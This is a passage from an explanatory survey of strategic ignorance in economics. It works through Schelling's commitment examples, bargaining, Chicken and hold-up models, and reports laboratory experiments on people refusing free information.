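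In all these cases, the ignorant person doesn't know where the other person is, what he has done or what he has said. Conrads and Irlenbusch read Schelling more broadly, as saying that a bargainer who doesn't know what a deal is worth to the other side has an advantage, because it is then up to the better-informed side to avoid a breakdown. In their example, an urgent job comes in while only one of two business partners is in the office. She picks the tasks she likes without phoning to ask what he prefers, and can say afterwards that she didn't know. This is a natural extension, but the mechanism is weaker, because a bargainer who doesn't know the other side's payoffs can still hear his final offer and give in to it.

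### What the refusal has to achieve

For ignorance to work as a commitment, several things have to happen in order:

1. The bargainer cuts herself off from the other side's position, offers or threats.
2. The other side sees her do it, or learns of it, before making a commitment of its own.
3. She cannot quietly undo it.
4. The other side sees that nothing it announces can now change what she does, and it chooses its own best response to what it expects of her.

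A refusal to be informed has no effect on the other side once that side has committed itself. Schelling remarks that being out of town when a messenger brings a threat does no good if the sender is already committed to carrying it out. Leaving a delivered letter unopened does not help either, since the sender has already acted on the assumption that it would be read. Forgetting also fails, because nobody can convincingly promise to forget.

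Refusing to hear a threat can be worse than hearing it if the person making the threat doesn't notice the refusal. He may feel obliged to carry out the threat because he thinks it got through, and both sides suffer. This is why Schelling wanted soldiers facing a riot to show by their blank faces that the crowd's jeers and threats weren't reaching them.

### Dividing a hundred points

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, analyse a game that makes the argument precise. Two players divide 100 points. The first player demands a whole number of points, and then the second does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

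Here and below, the players care only about their own points. If she sees his demand before making hers, she can do no better than take what is left. He demands 99, and she takes 1 because it is better than nothing. In another equilibrium, he demands all 100 and she lets him have it, since she would get nothing either way.

Now suppose she can refuse in advance to see his demand, and he knows whether she has refused. If she refuses, her demand can't depend on his, so the two demands are in effect simultaneous even though he still moves first. An equal split is then an equilibrium, because if each expects the other to demand 50, neither can gain by demanding anything else. The same is true of every other division that adds up to exactly 100, such as 30 for him and 70 for her, or 99 for him and 1 for her. Her refusal takes away his power to dictate the split, but the rules of the game don't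 determine what the new split will be.

Poulsen and Roos assume that the players will choose 50 each, because it is the only exact division that gives them equal amounts. They rely on Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to expect it. Schelling had put the same problem to 40 people, who had to claim shares of $100 without communicating, and 36 claimed $50.

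But an equal split isn't always the obvious one. Schelling also asked people to imagine two taxpayers, with incomes of $100 and $150, who together owe $25. Each writes down how much he will pay, and if the amounts fall short of $25, each has to pay the full $25. This is the same problem as dividing a $25 refund, but 12 of his 16 respondents had the poorer taxpayer pay $10 and the richer one $15. Mentioning the incomes was enough to change which split seemed obvious. A player who refuses to see a demand therefore has to consider which split the other side will find obvious for the two of them in particular.

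Even so, refusing to look is better for her on average if there is more than a 2% chance that he will demand 50 or less. If she looks, she gets 1. If she refuses and demands 50, she gets 50 whenever he demands 50 or less. He, in turn, may wonder whether she will demand 50 or lose her nerve and demand 1. If he demands 50, he is sure to get it, but if he demands 99, he gets it only when she loses her nerve. He does better on average by demanding 50 if he thinks there is at least about an even chance that she will demand 50.

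### Two drivers

In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

Suppose he can lock his steering wheel in place and she can see him do it. If he locks it, she gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves, and he gets 4. Now suppose that before he can lock the wheel, she puts up a screen that hides his car from her, and he can see the screen. Locking the wheel no longer affects what she does, so they again choose as if at the same moment.

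That game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, called the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then gives an expected payoff of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, and going straight gives 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. The two are equal, so neither driver gains by changing.

| | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that he has locked his wheel | 2 | 4 |
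| Screen up, he goes straight and she swerves | 2 | 4 |
| Screen up, both are unpredictable | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Screen up, she goes straight and he swerves | 4 | 2 |

In equilibrium, then, she does at least as well with the screen as she would if she saw his locked wheel, and she may do better. If both randomize, they crash one time in nine. Her payoff is then 0.67 higher than if she had seen the locked wheel, but his is 1.33 lower, so their combined payoff falls.

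In the mixed equilibrium, refusing to look becomes more attractive as crashes get worse. If a crash gave each driver −6 points instead of 0, each would swerve eight times in nine. Her expected payoff would rise to about 2.89, and they would crash only one time in 81, because the greater danger makes both of them more careful. But this depends on each judging the other's carefulness correctly. If he went straight twice as often as she expected, she would get only about 1.8 points on average by going straight.

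The pedestrian who keeps her eyes on the ground does better than the driver with the screen. The driver can still swerve, so her ignorance leaves it uncertain what she will do. The pedestrian walks straight on because she has seen no reason not to, and the person coming towards her knows that she will. In the payoffs of Chicken, she gets 4 and he gets 2. The ignorant parachutist is in an even stronger position, because she doesn't know which way to go and so couldn't walk to her partner even if she wanted to. Ignorance helps a bargainer most when it also makes her unable, or visibly unlikely, to accommodate the other side.

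### When both refuse, and other difficulties

The tactic works on the street only if the other pedestrian looks up. If both look down, they collide. Suppose each gets 3 if both look up and share the sidestepping, and the payoffs are otherwise those of Chicken. Deciding whether to look up is then also a game of Chicken. If neither can tell beforehand what the other will do, they return to the mixed equilibrium, where each looks down one time in three and they collide one time in nine. Schelling's crossed letters pose the same problem. Two parachutists who don't know each other's positions are less badly off, because neither has a partner to wait for and both can head for a landmark. On one of Schelling's maps, seven out of eight people chose the bridge.

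The other side may also doubt that the refusal is real. Suppose he thinks an accomplice may have told her his demand even though she refused to see it. If he demands 50, he gets it whether or not she knows. If he demands 99, he gets it only if she knows, because otherwise she demands 50 and both get nothing. He should demand 99 only if he thinks it more than about 50.5% likely that she knows. Her refusal can therefore work even when he has considerable doubt, but she must not control the chance of a leak. If she could look in secret, she would, and he would expect her to. In the version of the game that Poulsen and Roos use to study a hidden choice, she looks and he takes nearly everything.

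Refusing also means missing offers that she would have liked. If he demands only 40, her blind demand of 50 leaves 10 points unclaimed. If he demands 55, she gets nothing, but she could have had 45 by looking. Suppose some first movers always demand 55, while the others demand 99 from a player who looks and 50 from one who doesn't. She does better by refusing if fewer than about 52% of first movers always demand 55. Refusing makes sense when the first mover would exploit her knowing his demand, but not when his demand is fixed and fairly reasonable.

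Schelling recognised this drawback. He wrote that a rational player can't simply turn off her hearing aid when the two players need each other's cooperation and don't yet know which outcome is best for both. When the parachutists have landed near each other but far from the only landmark on the map, both would walk much less if they could talk.

### Imperfect observation

Bagwell (1995) showed in *Commitment and observability in games* that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even a slight error. This is a difficulty for commitments of every kind.

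The card game shows how this can happen. Looking raises Ann's payoff from 25 to 50 if Ben contradicts her, but she gets at most 1 if he agrees with her. Suppose Ben has a detector that reports whether she looked and is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that she won't look, he must treat every report of a look as a mistake, so he contradicts her whatever the detector reports. But then she does better by looking, so there is no equilibrium in which she is certain not to look. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is the one in which she looks, he agrees with her, and each gets 1, as if he had no detector.

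The earlier camera missed nearly half of all peeks but still deterred Ann, because it never reported a peek that hadn't happened and Ben could treat a report as proof. The 99% detector is more accurate overall, but its occasional false alarms give Ben a reason to dismiss every alarm. If Ann wants to prove that she is ignorant, a check that never accuses her falsely is more useful than one that catches every peek.

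van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria with random behaviour. His game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, provided the errors are rare. The same is true of the card game. With the 99% detector, Ann looks about one time in five. Ben contradicts her when the detector reports no look, and agrees with her a little over half the time when it reports one. She expects about 24.9, almost as much as with perfect observation, and he expects about 20. If the detector is right 99.9% of the time, she looks only about one time in forty. An occasional real peek is what makes it worthwhile for Ben to take alarms seriously.

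*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the defence to games with any number of players. They proved that, unless the payoffs are specially balanced, at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach with perfect observation is close to an equilibrium outcome when observation errors are small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on a game like Bagwell's, in which experienced players' behaviour did not support his result.

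A small cost of checking can undermine a commitment as much as a small error can. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, if the second mover has to pay even a little to observe the first move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. If Ben is sure that Ann hasn't looked, he has no reason to pay for a check, and if she knows that he won't check, she has no reason not to look. Random checks can solve this problem in the card game. Suppose a check costs Ben 0.1 and always reveals the truth. In one equilibrium, he checks 25 times in 49, Ann looks one time in ten, and he contradicts her unless he has caught her looking. Her expected payoff is still 25.

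In the division and driving games, slight errors have a different effect, because the first mover's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously. If she sees his steering wheel almost perfectly, there is still an equilibrium in which he goes straight and she swerves, but there is now also one in which she goes straight and he swerves. In both, the driver who swerves expects the other to go straight and dismisses any sign to the contrary. Similarly, if she sees his demand with a slight chance of error, every exact division is an equilibrium, including an even split. So in theory she can gain something by blurring her view of his demand instead of refusing to see it, though they would both still need a reason to expect an even split.

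## Staying uninformed to win better behaviour from a partner

A bargainer who refuses to hear a demand wants the other side to give way. People can also stay uninformed for a friendlier reason, because a partner who knows this may be more willing to invest, work hard or trust them.

### Hold-up

A manufacturer buys a part from the only firm that makes it. The part is worth 50 to her, or 100 if she first spends 30 on improving her own product. The supplier then names a price, which she can accept or refuse. The improvement adds 50 in value and costs 30, so the two would jointly gain 20 from it.

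If the supplier can see that she made the improvement, he charges 100. She can't recover the 30 she spent, so she loses 30. She foresees this and doesn't invest. He charges 50, which leaves him with 50 and her with nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises when one party has to sink money into a relationship before the two have agreed how to share the return.

If the supplier stays ignorant, for example by declining a tour of her factory, that alone doesn't solve the problem. If he always charged 50, she would always invest, and he would do better to charge 100. If he always charged 100, she would never invest, and he would do better to charge 50. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. She invests half the time, so he expects 50 from either price. He charges 50 with probability 0.6, so investing brings her 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, exactly what it costs. On average,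 he still gets 50 and she still gets nothing.

His ignorance leads her to invest, which is worth 10 on average (half of 20). But one time in five he asks for 100 when she hasn't invested, and a deal worth 50 falls through. That loses 10 on average, which cancels the gain. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, proved that hiding the investment gains nothing in a one-offer setting of this kind.

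Gul also showed that if the seller can keep making offers with little time between them, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller takes the whole surplus. A buyer who turns down a price of 100 knows that another offer is coming, so she can recover what she spent. In the example, the seller would end up with about 70, since the buyer needs to keep 30 to cover her costs. His ignorance is then worth about 20 to him and still nothing to her.

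With a single offer, the supplier does best if he is ignorant only some of the time. Suppose he has a 40% chance of finding out what the part is worth to her. When he finds out, he charges exactly that, and when he doesn't, he charges 50. Investing still brings her 0.6 × 50 = 30, so she is willing to invest half the time. He no longer risks charging 100, so no deal falls through. The total rises to 60, and he gets all of it. If his chance of finding out were any higher, she would stop investing and his gain would fall back to 50. He should therefore turn down a free device that always told him the part's value to her, provided she could see him do it.

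Lau (2008), in *Information and bargaining in the hold‐up problem*, found more generally that an intermediate degree of ignorance gives the highest total payoff with one round of bargaining, while complete ignorance does with repeated bargaining. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, explain why partial ignorance can work. Some of the buyer's private information gives her a reason to invest, and some only makes deals fail. Careful control of what the seller learns can prevent those failures while preserving the buyer's reason to invest.

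The buyer herself gains if the marginal cost of her investment rises as she invests more. Suppose she chooses the probability f that the improvement succeeds, at a cost of 30f + ½κf². When κ is zero, this is the example above, with f as the probability that she invests. When κ is positive, each equal increase in f costs more than the last. The supplier sees neither her spending nor the result.

| κ | Chance of success she chooses | Chance he charges 50 | Her payoff | Total | Best possible total |
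|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

She gains from higher costs up to κ = 40. At 40, even if she is sure he will charge 50, she won't raise the chance of success above one half, because the next step would cost more than it brings in. Above one half, he would want to charge 100. The rising cost has the same effect as a promise not to invest too much, and he can rely on it without seeing anything.

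The table applies a two-value example from Krähmer's *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (2024). Krähmer proves that the buyer gains whenever costs rise in this way and she invests at all. When the improvement can be of many sizes, the hold-up problem can disappear if a long shot at a breakthrough costs less than a dependable improvement of the same average size. If the dependable improvement is cheaper, the buyer always invests too little, because a seller who can predict what the part is worth to her can charge exactly that.

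Suppose instead that the supplier could see the odds of success but not the result. If κ is zero and the buyer could prove to him that her improvement had exactly an even chance of working, he would be willing to charge 50, and her expected payoff would be 25 − 15 = 10. Condorelli and Szentes studied buyers who can commit themselves in this way. When the supplier can't see the odds, the buyer can't commit to them, because at a price of 50 she would gain by secretly raising them.

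Letting him see her spending can also hurt him. Suppose she can spend 10 to improve the odds that the part will be valuable to her, and he never learns its actual value:

| Value of the part to her | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if she doesn't spend | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance if she spends 10 | 10% | 50% | 40% |

If the seller can see whether the buyer has invested, his best price is 50 when she hasn't and 100 when she has. She expects 40 if she doesn't invest and 30 if she does, so she doesn't, and he gets 50. If he can't see, she is better off investing at either price, so she invests and he charges 100. He then expects 90 and she expects 30. Seeing her choice costs him 40, gains her 10 and reduces the total from 120 to 90. *Information and the hold‐up problem* (Hermalin and Katz, 2009) establishes conditions under which observing the investment has all of these effects,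 and others under which it raises investment and welfare, so a seller has to know which case he is in before he refuses to look.

### Arm's-length relationships

Ignorance can also make a threat believable. Suppose working hard lowers an employee's payoff by 3 but raises his project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, and keeping his job is worth 10 to him. His manager sees only whether the project succeeds. If she dismisses him after any failure, working hard raises his chance of keeping the job by 0.4, which is worth 4 to him, so he works hard.

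If she listens to explanations, in 60% of failures she hears one good enough to make her keep him, such as a supplier who let him down. He then loses the job after only 40% of failures, so working hard is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6 to him, which is too little to keep him doing it. He would have kept working hard if she had forgiven no more than a quarter of failures.

An employer who hears a good excuse may want to keep the employee, even if she would have dismissed him without hearing it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he has a good excuse, and that keeping him is worth 2 more to her than replacing him if he has one and 5 less if he doesn't. If she hasn't heard his explanation, keeping him is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 on average, so she replaces him. A contract that obliges her to dismiss him wouldn't let her listen and still dismiss him, because both of them would want to cancel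 it once she had heard a good excuse.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that cheaper information about an employee's performance can weaken incentives, because better information makes it harder for an employer to commit not to renegotiate.

If a success is worth 20 to the manager, she expects 18 when she keeps her distance. When she listens, she expects 10 from the project plus 0.6 from keeping the employees with good excuses. The direct effect of listening is a gain of only 0.12, because only one project in ten would fail if the employee kept working hard. The strategic effect is a loss of about 7.5, because he works less when she listens.

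She also has to make it hard for herself to become informed later. Once a project has failed, she can no longer affect the effort he put into it, and hearing the explanation is worth 1.2 to her on average. If listening is free, she will listen, and he will expect her to. If it costs her 2, she won't, and her threat remains credible. If new reporting software then cuts the cost to 0.5, she will inquire after every failure, he will stop working hard, and her expected payoff will fall from 18 to 10.35.

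Crémer briefly applies the idea to the theory of the firm, which deals with what a company should do itself and what it should buy from others. A company can usually investigate a delay in its own workshop more easily than one at an independent supplier, so its threat to drop the supplier may be more believable than a similar threat to the workshop, even if both do the same work at the same price.

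A manager who keeps her distance will replace some employees who were only unlucky. In the example, this is still the better policy if a success is worth more than 1.5 to her. The argument also assumes that the explanation reveals nothing about effort. If listening showed whether an employee had worked hard, and the manager preferred to replace those who hadn't, it could strengthen his incentive to work.

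### Learning only part of what a product is worth

Customer reviews on apps like Yelp help people choose better if prices stay the same. But shops may raise their prices once customers know more about what they want. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, asked what a buyer should know about a product if a monopolist will set the price in response.

In the main example, the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to the buyer, and the seller loses nothing by giving it up. If the buyer learns nothing about its value, she will pay up to the average of 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and takes the whole surplus. If she learns its exact value, she will pay a price p with probability 1 − p. The seller's best price is still 0.5, but he sells only half the time, so he expects 0.25 and she expects 0.125. The remaining 0.125 of the surplus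 is lost because she doesn't buy when the product is worth less than 0.5 to her.

Suppose instead that she learns only whether her value is above 0.62. Her estimate is then about 0.81 if it is and 0.31 if it isn't. The seller can charge 0.81 and sell 38% of the time, or charge 0.31 and always sell. Either way he earns about 0.31 on average. If he charges 0.31, she expects to gain 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, more than she would by learning her exact value.

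Roesler and Szentes found the best possible signal for the buyer. It spreads her estimates of the good's value between about 0.2 and 0.87 so that the chance of an estimate of at least s is roughly 0.2/s. For instance, she is willing to pay 0.4 about half the time. The seller then expects the same income from every price in that range. He charges the lowest, and she always buys.

| What she learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Her payoff | His payoff |
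|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whether her value is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| The best signal for her | 0.2 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Her exact value | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The proof starts from any signal the buyer could receive and the profit the seller makes under it. It then shows that some less informative signal gives him the same profit at every price in a range whose lowest price equals that profit. The buyer always buys at that lowest price, so no gains from trade are lost and she gets everything he doesn't. The last step is to find the lowest such profit that the true distribution of values allows. In this example it is about 0.204, so no signal could push his profit lower.

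The buyer's signal never changes whether she buys, and about a fifth of the time she pays more than the product is worth to her. The signal helps her only by keeping the price down. If the price stayed at 0.2, learning her exact value would raise her payoff by about 0.02, because she could avoid the bad purchases. But if she learned it, the seller would raise the price to 0.5, and that increase would cost her about 0.19.

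This works only if the seller knows what kind of signal she gets, although he never sees its content. If she could study the product further in secret, she would do so to gain the extra 0.02, and he would price accordingly. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) analyses a buyer who can privately buy any signal she likes. When learning is free, there are several equilibria, which the buyer and seller rank the same way. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst of these equilibria. A shopper who can easily look things up unobserved therefore shouldn't expect the low price.

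### Cooperating without looking

Someone who asks a colleague to proofread a paper will be pleased if he agrees at once, and warier if he first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains such reactions with the envelope game. In each round, a woman receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by betraying her partner. The gain is low with probability p and high otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or betray him. He sees both choices and either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues it, there is another round with probability w.

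| | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | a | b |
| She betrays him, temptation low | c_l | d |
| She betrays him, temptation high | c_h | d |

Betrayal always gives a higher short-run payoff than cooperation (c_h > c_l > a > 0) and always hurts him (b > 0 > d). Low temptations are more common than high ones. Betrayal hurts him enough that he would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low, so pb + (1 − p)d < 0.

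Suppose he ends the relationship if she opens the envelope or betrays him. If she always cooperates without looking, she expects a/(1 − w) in total. If she looks, he will leave whatever she does next, so she might as well betray him, and on average she gets the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

If he instead lets her look and leaves only when she betrays him, she can wait for a high temptation and give in to it. Cooperation then requires a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, which is harder to satisfy.

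For example, suppose cooperation gives each of them 1 a round and betrayal loses him 5. Her gain from betraying him is 2 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.9. Cooperation is then worth 10 to her in total and the average temptation is 7.6, so she cooperates if she doesn't look. If he let her look, she would cooperate until she drew a 30 and then take it. Her expected total would be about 24 and his about −0.7, so he is right to leave as soon as she opens an envelope. With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation lasts without looking until the high temptation reaches 42, but with looking only until it reaches 10.

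Hoffman and colleagues argue that he does better by paying attention to whether she looks, even if she never does, provided there is some small chance that she will. They also simulated two populations in which successful strategies spread, whether by learning or by evolution, from 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of a. The populations settled on cooperating without looking, cooperating while looking, or betrayal, broadly under the conditions in which each is an equilibrium.

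*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes the same argument for people who meet only once. It can work, for example, when cooperation has the higher expected payoff for someone who doesn't know how tempting betrayal is. Suppose she gets 5 from cooperating, while betrayal gives her 2 four times in five and 12 one time in five, an average of 4. She cooperates if she hasn't looked, but betrays him one time in five if she has. With the same payoffs to him as before, he deals with her if he sees that she hasn't looked and otherwise walks away, leaving her with nothing. She would average 6.4 if she could look without his knowing.

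The model's weakest point as an account of everyday life is its assumption that nobody can look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that calculation often shows, in the questions people ask and in slower reactions, wider pupils or a stammer. In one experiment they cite, people read about someone returning a lost wallet and thought better of that person if they returned it without hesitating. That result fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that hesitation suggests a weaker wish to do the right thing.

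The model doesn't predict that trust will arise, either. If he will leave no matter what she does, her best choice is to betray him, and if she always betrays him, his best choice is to leave. Leaving and betraying is therefore an equilibrium for any payoffs the model allows.

Hoffman and colleagues also apply the model to love, principled politicians and taboos against putting a price on certain things, though they admit that much of this is untested. The economist Robert Frank had already proposed that love visibly commits people to staying with their partners. Critics objected that someone in love today might leave tomorrow. The model requires only that people in love can't secretly weigh up the alternatives, but Hoffman and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown this.

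If their account of taboos is right, refusing to consider a trade-off can benefit the person who refuses and harm everyone else. They give the example of bans on euthanasia, where people earn trust by refusing to discuss a ban's benefits and harms, while society suffers the effects of a policy that nobody has weighed up.

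## Laboratory experiments on refusing information

The arguments for staying visibly ignorant assume that people will see the benefit of refusing free information, and that their partners will notice the refusal and behave differently. Neither assumption is obviously true, and economists have tested both on paid volunteers in bargaining games simple enough for the results to be compared with the theory.

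### Refusing to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen play the division game, in which two players claim shares of 100 points in turn. Each person kept one role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The 100 points were worth about $3.60, and people earned about $31 on average for 45 minutes. After every round, both players learned what the other had claimed and whether the second mover had looked at the first mover's claim.

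Each subject played one of four versions. In the visible version, the second mover decided in advance whether to see the first mover's demand, and he knew her decision before making it. In the two hidden versions, he made his demand without knowing her decision, because she either decided in secret beforehand or decided afterward. In the last version, she always saw the demand.

| Version | Subjects | Second movers who refused | Points when refusing | Points when looking |
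|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | 72 | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, decided before the demand | 44 | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Hidden, decided after the demand | 64 | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| Always sees the demand | 74 | – | – | 34.6 |

The theory predicts that everyone refuses in the visible version and nobody does in the hidden ones. Fewer than 40% refused in the first round of the visible version, but the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round and passed 85% towards the end. In the hidden versions, the share settled at roughly 10%.

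When the first mover could see that his partner had refused the information, the two usually split evenly. He demanded exactly 50 in 343 of the 382 rounds in which she had refused, and she demanded exactly 50 in 337 of them. When she had chosen to look at the information, he demanded 63 on average.

The first mover got far less than the 99 points that theory gives him against a player who looks, because people punish greed. Among second movers who always saw the demand, 22% of those facing a demand of 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, which left both players with nothing. When the demand was 80, 70% did so. Looking therefore hurt the second mover less than in theory, and refusing gained him about 15 points instead of 49. The first mover earned about 46 points either way, so almost all of the gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. The players reached agreement 93% of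 the time after a refusal and 76% of the time after a look, because a second mover who can't see a greedy demand can't punish it.

The 15-point figure compares people who chose to refuse with people who didn't, and the refusals came mostly in later rounds, when everyone had more practice. Comparing whole groups is safer. Second movers in the visible version, including those who looked, averaged about 42 points a round, compared with 34.6 for those who always saw the demand. First movers averaged about 3 points less in the visible version. Each version ran in only three or four sessions, in which the same people met repeatedly, so the hundreds of rounds are weaker evidence than the same number of independent rounds would be.

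### When nobody can see the refusal

The refusal rate fell from 71% to 18% and 11% in the hidden versions, so most refusals depended on the first mover knowing about them. If second movers had refused mainly to avoid seeing an insulting demand, they would have refused just as often in secret. First movers in the hidden versions also demanded about 60, as they did when the second mover always looked. The few second movers who refused in secret usually asked for about half, so their claims often clashed with the first movers' demands.

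The two hidden versions are the same game in theory, since the first mover can't react to the second mover's decision in either. In the early rounds, second movers refused information somewhat more often when they decided first, as if deciding first gave them some influence, but this difference faded.

About one second mover in ten kept refusing the information in secret, although this earned them 9 to 12 fewer points a round. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier analysis of the same data, Poulsen (2007) calculated that when the second mover decided after the demand, enough second movers demanded 50 blind to make 50 the first mover's most profitable demand too. Most first movers didn't notice and kept demanding 60 on average.

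Subjects knew from the first round that they should look when their choice was hidden, but they needed many rounds to learn to refuse when it was visible. Poulsen suggests that people come to the laboratory in the habit of treating information as good and have to unlearn it. Poulsen and Roos found that a second mover was more likely to refuse if refusing had paid well for her in earlier rounds, and that refusals rose with practice even after accounting for this effect. This is a reason for caution in applying the results outside the laboratory, where few negotiators get fifteen quick attempts at the same bargain with feedback on each.

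The experiment also made refusing easier than it usually is. The software announced the second mover's choice and held her to it, and Poulsen says he deliberately left out how people create such a commitment. Refusing also led to an equal split, which few people resent. First movers responded to a refusal by demanding more than 50 only five times in 382. A refusal that would give the refuser the larger share might meet with more hostility, but this design can't test that.

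### When the chance to look is the problem

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Poulsen and Tan (2007), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, had the responder state in advance the smallest offer he would accept. At the same time, the proposer decided whether to learn that figure for free before making her offer.

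A proposer who looks at the responder's minimum never loses a deal by offering too little. But a responder who expects her to look can demand nearly everything, and she will still be better off paying. Refusing to look doesn't protect her, because he sets his minimum without knowing whether she refused. She is in the same position as Ann was when alone with the card.

Conrads and Irlenbusch report that in this experiment a third of the proposers stayed uninformed and offered half, and that responders set lower minimums when proposers could not look at them. Poulsen and Tan found that more proposers looked over time. Most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, even when the responder's minimum was higher. The chance to look therefore reduced proposers' earnings only slightly, by much less than the theory predicts. In an earlier version, Poulsen and Tan (2004) also reported that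 it made outcomes less efficient.

The proposers who stayed uninformed gave up information they could have used and got nothing from the responder in return. They weren't making a commitment. A proposer who plans to offer half anyway has little need to know the responder's minimum, and she may prefer not to find out that he is greedy.

### Not knowing what an offer does to the other side

Conrads and Irlenbusch studied ignorance of a different kind. Between August 2010 and April 2011, 592 people in Cologne each played a single round for money. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The payoffs depended on which of two equally likely cases had come up:

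| | Conflict case | Aligned case |
|---|---|---|
| Offer A | €6 for proposer, €1 for responder | €6 for proposer, €5 for responder |
| Offer B | €4 for proposer, €5 for responder | €4 for proposer, €1 for responder |

The responder always knew the case. The experiment varied whether the proposer knew it and how much the responder knew about the proposer's knowledge. Offer A is unfavourable to the responder in the conflict case. Each responder said whether he would accept A and whether he would accept B before learning which the proposer had offered, so the rejection rates below cover every responder in the conflict case.

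| Treatment | People | Proposers who chose not to look | Unfavourable offer rejected, proposer informed | Unfavourable offer rejected, proposer ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: proposer always knows | 64 | no choice | 31% (5 of 16) | – |
| Non-Transparency: proposer never knows | 64 | no choice | – | 6% (1 of 16) |
| Choice: responder sees whether she looked | 190 | 24% | 60% (21 of 35) | 42% (5 of 12) |
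| Uncertain revelation: looking fails half the time | 210 | 24% | 60% (12 of 20) | 32% (10 of 31) |
| Hidden: responder can't tell whether she looked | 64 | 12% | 50% (8 of 16) | same responders |

Proposers clearly benefited when the rules kept them ignorant. They earned €5.69 on average when they never knew which case applied and €5.19 when they always did. Thirty of the 32 uninformed proposers offered A. When proposers knew they were in the conflict case, 44% gave up the larger payoff and offered B.

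Choosing ignorance pays only if enough responders accept the unfavourable offer. A proposer who looks can offer B in the conflict case and A in the aligned case. Responders almost always accept these offers, so she averages €5. If she offers A without looking, she gets €6 in the aligned case, but in the conflict case she gets it only if the responder accepts. She averages at least €5 only if two-thirds or more of responders accept A in the conflict case. When ignorance was imposed, 94% accepted. In the Choice treatment only 58% did, so refusing to look brought in about €4.75 on average.

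The 25-cent loss from looking combines a direct gain and a strategic loss. If responders had been as harsh towards a proposer who hadn't looked as towards one who had, the blind proposer would have averaged €4.20. The direct effect of looking was therefore a gain of 30 cents, because she could switch to B when A was risky. The strategic effect was a loss of 55 cents, because responders rejected A more often from somebody who had looked. A proposer who would offer A whatever she found did better by refusing the information, getting €4.75 instead of €4.20.

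The proposers who refused were often of this kind. Asked what they would have offered if they had known they were in the conflict case, 12 of the 23 said A. Only 3 of the 35 proposers who looked and found themselves in that case offered it. The refusers were also too optimistic, since 19 of the 23 expected the responder to accept A from a proposer who hadn't looked, but only 58% of responders did. Among the proposers who looked, only 36% thought the responder would accept A from someone who hadn't looked, while 56% thought he would accept it from someone who had.

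### Why it helps if the responder can't be sure

In the Choice treatment, an ignorant proposer had turned down information she could have seen with one click, and the responder could reasonably hold this against her. In the treatment with uncertain revelation, she might have tried to look and failed, as 38 of the 63 ignorant proposers had. A responder who would punish deliberate ignorance but not bad luck therefore had good reason not to punish her. Responders rejected the unfavourable offer 32% of the time in this treatment, compared with 42% in the Choice treatment.

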